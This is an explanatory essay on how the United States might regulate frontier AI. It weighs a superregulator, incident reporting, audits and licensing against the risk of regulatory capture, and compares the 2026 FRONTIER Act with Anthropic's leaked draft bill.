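At least eight federal agencies already have authority over some use of AI. The FDA covers medical devices, the Department of Housing and Urban Development covers bias in housing, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau covers credit. The Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with unsafe products, the Federal Trade Commission with misleading advertising, and the Department of Transportation with self-driving cars. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examines hiring tools, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has worked on rules for brokers and investment advisers.

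Guha and colleagues therefore advise against an AI "superregulator". Congress or the President would have to divide powers between the new body and existing agencies without duplicating them. The new body would know less than those agencies about employment or medicine, and it might hire away the few AI experts they have. Earlier reorganisations have a poor record, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson compared them to fad diets because presidents took them up eagerly with little success.

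As one alternative, the co-authors suggest an office of AI policy experts within the executive branch that would help other agencies. They would model it on the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress more than 750 reports over 23 years before its suspension in 1995. They acknowledge that agencies might ignore the office if consultation were optional and resent it if consultation were compulsory.

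The case against a superregulator is strong if the new body would take over the regulation of housing, cars and medical devices, but weaker if it would be a small agency for frontier models. The eight agencies mostly regulate particular uses, and none is the obvious one to examine a general-purpose model that could help someone break into computer systems. Guha and colleagues themselves observe that no agency has jurisdiction over all AI, and that registers spread across several agencies would make broad trends harder to see. Hadfield's registry would leave existing powers where they are and pass its findings to the relevant departments, but somebody would still have to make those departments act on them.

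### Incident reports and outside audits

Guha and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting as a better first step. Regulators would collect reports of harms and malfunctions, look for patterns, and decide whether new rules were needed. Medical device makers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and agencies responsible for aviation, workplace safety and computer security run similar schemes. In the 2023 brief, Guha and colleagues say that incident reporting and audits would let the government learn about risks and check companies' claims "without drastically increasing its capacity".

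This is true of collecting incident reports but much less true of using them. Somebody has to work out which reports matter, whether the AI caused the harm, and who failed to report. The clinical-trial database is a warning here too, because the sponsors in that study had broken a duty to report.

Reporting saves effort partly because it starts only after something goes wrong. That approach is reasonable for frequent, limited faults such as bad medical advice, where lessons from early cases can prevent later ones. It is a poor main defence against a rare catastrophe, though reports of near misses would help. Bommasani and colleagues add, in favour of reporting, that existing agencies may already have the power to act on many of the problems that reports uncover, and that the cases where they lack that power would show legislators where a new law is needed.

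Outside audits would shift more of the technical work from government to private auditors, who would examine the models and test developers' claims under state supervision. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing is at an early stage, with no profession of certified auditors or settled standards. Financial auditing, by contrast, has standards both for how companies report their accounts and for how auditors check them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, sets the standards for auditors. Guha and colleagues propose a similar board for AI. They would also pool auditors' pay, so that auditors did not depend on the companies they examined, and restrict the sale of other services to audit clients.

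The licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Jack Clark propose would take on still more of the work. The government might require, for example, that a model not raise the risk of a biological weapon above the risk from existing non-AI tools, and let the private regulators devise the tests. This requirement is close to the comparison that Guha and his co-authors wanted between chatbots and Wikipedia. Officials would still need a way to tell whether the private tests had measured the risk properly.

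Audits reduce the number of people the government needs, but not the expertise those people must have. Officials who couldn't tell a sound safety test from a poor one would be no better at supervising auditors than at licensing models. However, they would have only a few audit firms to supervise, so they could spend longer on each.

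## Whether licensing would protect incumbents

Even a capable agency could do harm if its rules kept new companies out of the market. Guha and colleagues give two reasons to expect this from licensing, each requiring different evidence. The first is that a licence takes money and time to obtain, which favours companies that already have plenty of both, even if everyone acts in good faith. The second is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Established companies may back licensing because they hope to set standards that few rivals could meet.

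Guha and his co-authors write that licensing proposals may "purposefully, or unintentionally, gatekeep" the development of AI, but they don't accuse any particular company. They allow that industry standards may also make companies release models more responsibly.

### The cost of a licence

Guha and colleagues first cite evidence on the cost of developing medicines, from a study by Wouters, McKee and Luyten. The study covered 63 of the 355 new products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, and found that the median cost of bringing one to market was $1.141 billion. But this is the whole cost of research and development, much of which a company would have to pay even without a drug regulator. Some of the money goes on trials that companies run only because the FDA requires them, but that share can't be worked out from the total.

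A study of new high-risk medical devices approved between 2001 and 2018 found that they faced meaningful competition only from incumbents. This is closer to evidence that licensing protects incumbents, but patents and the difficulty of engineering such devices could produce the same pattern. To show that the approval process caused it, researchers would have to compare these devices with similar ones that needed no approval.

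Whether an AI licence would protect incumbents depends on how much it would add to what a developer already spends. Anderljung and colleagues accept that excessive regulation could stifle innovation, but they aim their proposals at "a particular subset of resource-intensive AI efforts". A company that can pay for the largest training runs can probably pay for a safety review too.

A hypothetical example shows how far this reply goes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill before Congress, sorts developers by revenue and spending. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a "very large" one at least $10 billion. Suppose that complying with a licence costs any company $60 million over three years. That is 6% of the smaller budget and 0.6% of the larger. The smaller developer bears ten times the burden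 relative to its budget, consistent with the article's argument, but this would seldom stop a company that can raise a billion dollars. For a start-up that spends $20 million in three years, the licence would cost three times its budget.

The effect on competition therefore depends mostly on whether the rules apply to small companies. A licence requirement for every AI system used in hiring or health care would apply to small software companies. So would a compute threshold that stayed fixed as training became cheaper.

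Delay could be a bigger obstacle than expense. An established developer can keep selling its current model while officials review the next one, but a newcomer waiting for its first licence has nothing to sell. Its model might also be out of date by the time officials approve it. Requiring licences only from rich companies wouldn't solve this problem, because the wait would put even a well-funded newcomer at a disadvantage.

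### Evidence from licensed occupations

Economists have studied licences for individual workers more closely. A 2015 White House report, which Guha and colleagues cite, found that licensing reduces employment in licensed occupations and lowers the pay of unlicensed workers relative to licensed ones with similar education and experience. Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether licensing raises or lowers wages and employment overall. Some find that it also harms consumers and makes it harder for workers to change occupation.

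This research supports the claim that licences keep people out, but it provides little evidence of how strong the effect would be in AI. A few months of compulsory training can deter thousands of would-be hairdressers, but a frontier licence would apply to a few companies that already employ lawyers and safety staff.

Some loss of competition may be worth accepting if licensing makes a service safer. The most helpful evidence for advocates of licensing comes from health care. D. Mark Anderson and three co-authors studied the effect of early midwifery laws on maternal mortality. Guha and colleagues report that this study and another on previously unregulated health care found that licensing improved the quality of service.

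Midwifery before those laws resembled frontier AI in that it had few rules, its customers could not easily judge quality, and mistakes could kill. But states could test midwives on skills that doctors already understood, while regulators don't have a comparable understanding of what makes a frontier model safe.

Stricter licences seem to bring smaller gains. The article cites as evidence studies of a medical service and of a rule requiring accountants to complete 150 hours of college credit. If AI is at all similar, a few basic requirements would achieve most of the benefit, and each further requirement would do more to keep out newcomers than to protect the public.

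The article's main evidence on regulatory capture is a 2017 study by Benjamin McMichael, which linked lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher probability that a state would license health care occupations. The study makes it plausible that AI companies would try to influence a licensing law, and they would find it easier to organise than physicians because there are so few of them. But it doesn't prove that the lobbying produced the laws, since the groups may have spent more where legislators were already sympathetic, and it doesn't show that the laws were bad for patients.

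Guha and colleagues also point to licensing's history of racial exclusion. According to David Bernstein, licensing in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the share of African Americans in those fields. Guha and colleagues worry that licences for machine-learning practitioners would likewise favour insiders in a field that is already unrepresentative.

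The Senate proposals of 2023 would have licensed companies instead of engineers, so the worry about occupational licensing does not apply to them directly, but a similar problem might arise. An occupational licence that required admission to a union or a school let that body decide who could work. If an AI licence required a favourable report from a private evaluator, a newcomer would similarly depend on the evaluator's fairness.

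### Open research

Guha and colleagues also expect licensing to reduce the number of people looking for faults in AI models. They describe a possible closed system in which only large corporations can afford to comply, and even academic research on advanced models may become infeasible. In the open alternative, many more people help build models and set standards.

Guha and his co-authors draw their argument for openness from computer security. NIST advises that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously scans hundreds of open-source programs for weaknesses and had found more than 30,000 issues by 2023. The co-authors doubt that companies can match this alone. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all put considerable resources into checking their AI systems before release, yet each had a well-publicised failure, sometimes within hours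 of launch.

The co-authors want government to be involved. They point to the public database of known software vulnerabilities, which a government-funded corporation runs. They also mention "responsible disclosure", in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it a chance to fix the problem before publishing. Federal standards have adopted this practice.

The comparison between open-source software and open AI models works better for finding faults than for fixing them. When maintainers fix a bug in an open-source program, most users will want to install the fix. If an open AI model turns out to help with cyberattacks, the developer can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep using the old one. Guha and colleagues accept that openness may increase misuse and that sensitive areas may need controls. But they argue that AI tools are already available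 worldwide, so American restrictions could suppress legitimate research without stopping much misuse. This argument is stronger for models that anyone can already download than for a new model that is more capable.

A licensing law could also protect outside research by exempting smaller models and requiring licensed developers to let independent researchers test the larger ones. If developers stopped releasing model parameters, however, that would still hinder researchers who need them, for instance to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour.

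The FRONTIER Act doesn't ban developers from releasing a frontier model's parameters. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lists such a release among the changes that can count as a "substantial modification" of the model. If it does, the developer would have to publish a new transparency report, which is a much smaller obstacle than a licence.

### What OpenAI has supported since 2023

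The capture claim can be tested against what companies did after 2023. Altman's request for a licensing agency in 2023 was the most obvious reason to suspect capture, since OpenAI led the field and would have been among the first to get a licence. But in May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a European-style system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be disastrous.

This change counts against the claim that Altman wanted a licence mainly for protection from rivals, because he would have had more reason to want one in 2025, after DeepSeek had shown how quickly a small company could catch up. It doesn't settle what he wanted in 2023. He may have been sincere, or he may have expected Congress to pass some law and hoped to influence it.

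In September 2026 OpenAI partly returned to its earlier position when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a meeting with legislators. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* noted that the company had never before supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the bill with four colleagues in July. It would not require a licence to build or release a model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Very large developers, which must also have had revenue above $5 billion over three years, would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the department. Ripon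 Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes another sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, as saying the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies".

The heaviest duties would thus fall on the incumbents. OpenAI is big enough to face all of them, so its support for the bill is hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller rivals. The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI, which gives any large developer another reason to support it.

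The Commerce Department could raise the size thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from having the rules extended to them later. It also gives the largest companies a reason to lobby for thresholds high enough to exempt them from the strictest oversight.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have outside evaluators check developers' models. Both would let the government stop a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The bills differ mainly in how much control they would give the government.

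Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
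|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a federal licence, which the government can revoke | Register and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | Commerce Department sets them | Commerce Department cannot set them |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce Department issues an order, which the developer can challenge | Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
| State powers | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Overrides similar rules and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

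Critics objected most to the treatment of evaluators and the role of the court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome checks at the lowest price. Like the other bill, the FRONTIER Act lets large developers pay for their annual audits, provided neither side has a financial interest in the other. The main difference between the bills is that a licensed evaluator can lose its licence if it approves models that turn out to lack adequate safeguards.

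Guha and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that gives Bullock some support. In Belgium, audits under detailed rules contained fewer errors and auditors became more independent. In the United States, inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board improved audit quality. Even so, the board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first to stop a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, as Hashim describes it, a judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin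 of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended parts of the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, and he promised to revise the wording on state powers. Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards.

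Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026) makes a different criticism, that Anthropic's draft bill would hold back its rivals. Anthropic based the draft on a policy framework it published in June. The framework covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By Huxiu's count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI qualify. It concludes that these five could adapt cheaply, while latecomers would have to pay heavily to enter the market. But a latecomer would have no obligations under the framework until it had grown very large, so this would be a modest obstacle at most.

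Huxiu also sees the clause that stops other federal agencies from suspending a model as a way for Anthropic to protect itself. It connects the clause to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for surveillance and lethal weapons. The motive is plausible, but the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, so this one alone is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted special treatment.

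Anthropic's draft fits the capture claim in its broad sense, because a leading company wrote rules for its own industry that would restrain the company less than the main bill would. According to Cimino, policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill. A Congress with more technical staff would have less need to ask companies for such drafts. The draft is an attempt at influence rather than a completed capture, since Congress has not adopted it. The FRONTIER Act has not become law either. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees in July.

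The draft does not fit the narrower claim that incumbents would seek strict licensing to keep out rivals, because Anthropic asked for weaker controls on evaluators and a more difficult process for stopping a model. If companies mainly use their influence to loosen the rules, abandoning licensing would not protect the public from regulatory capture and might give the companies what they want.

Licensing the evaluators could still create a barrier to entry to the evaluation market. Applicants under the FRONTIER Act would have to show they were independent of the AI industry, which employs many of the people able to test frontier models. If only two or three firms qualified, officials might hesitate to revoke a licence, because the largest developers would have few other evaluators to hire. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the state of this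 market and on the evaluators' independence.
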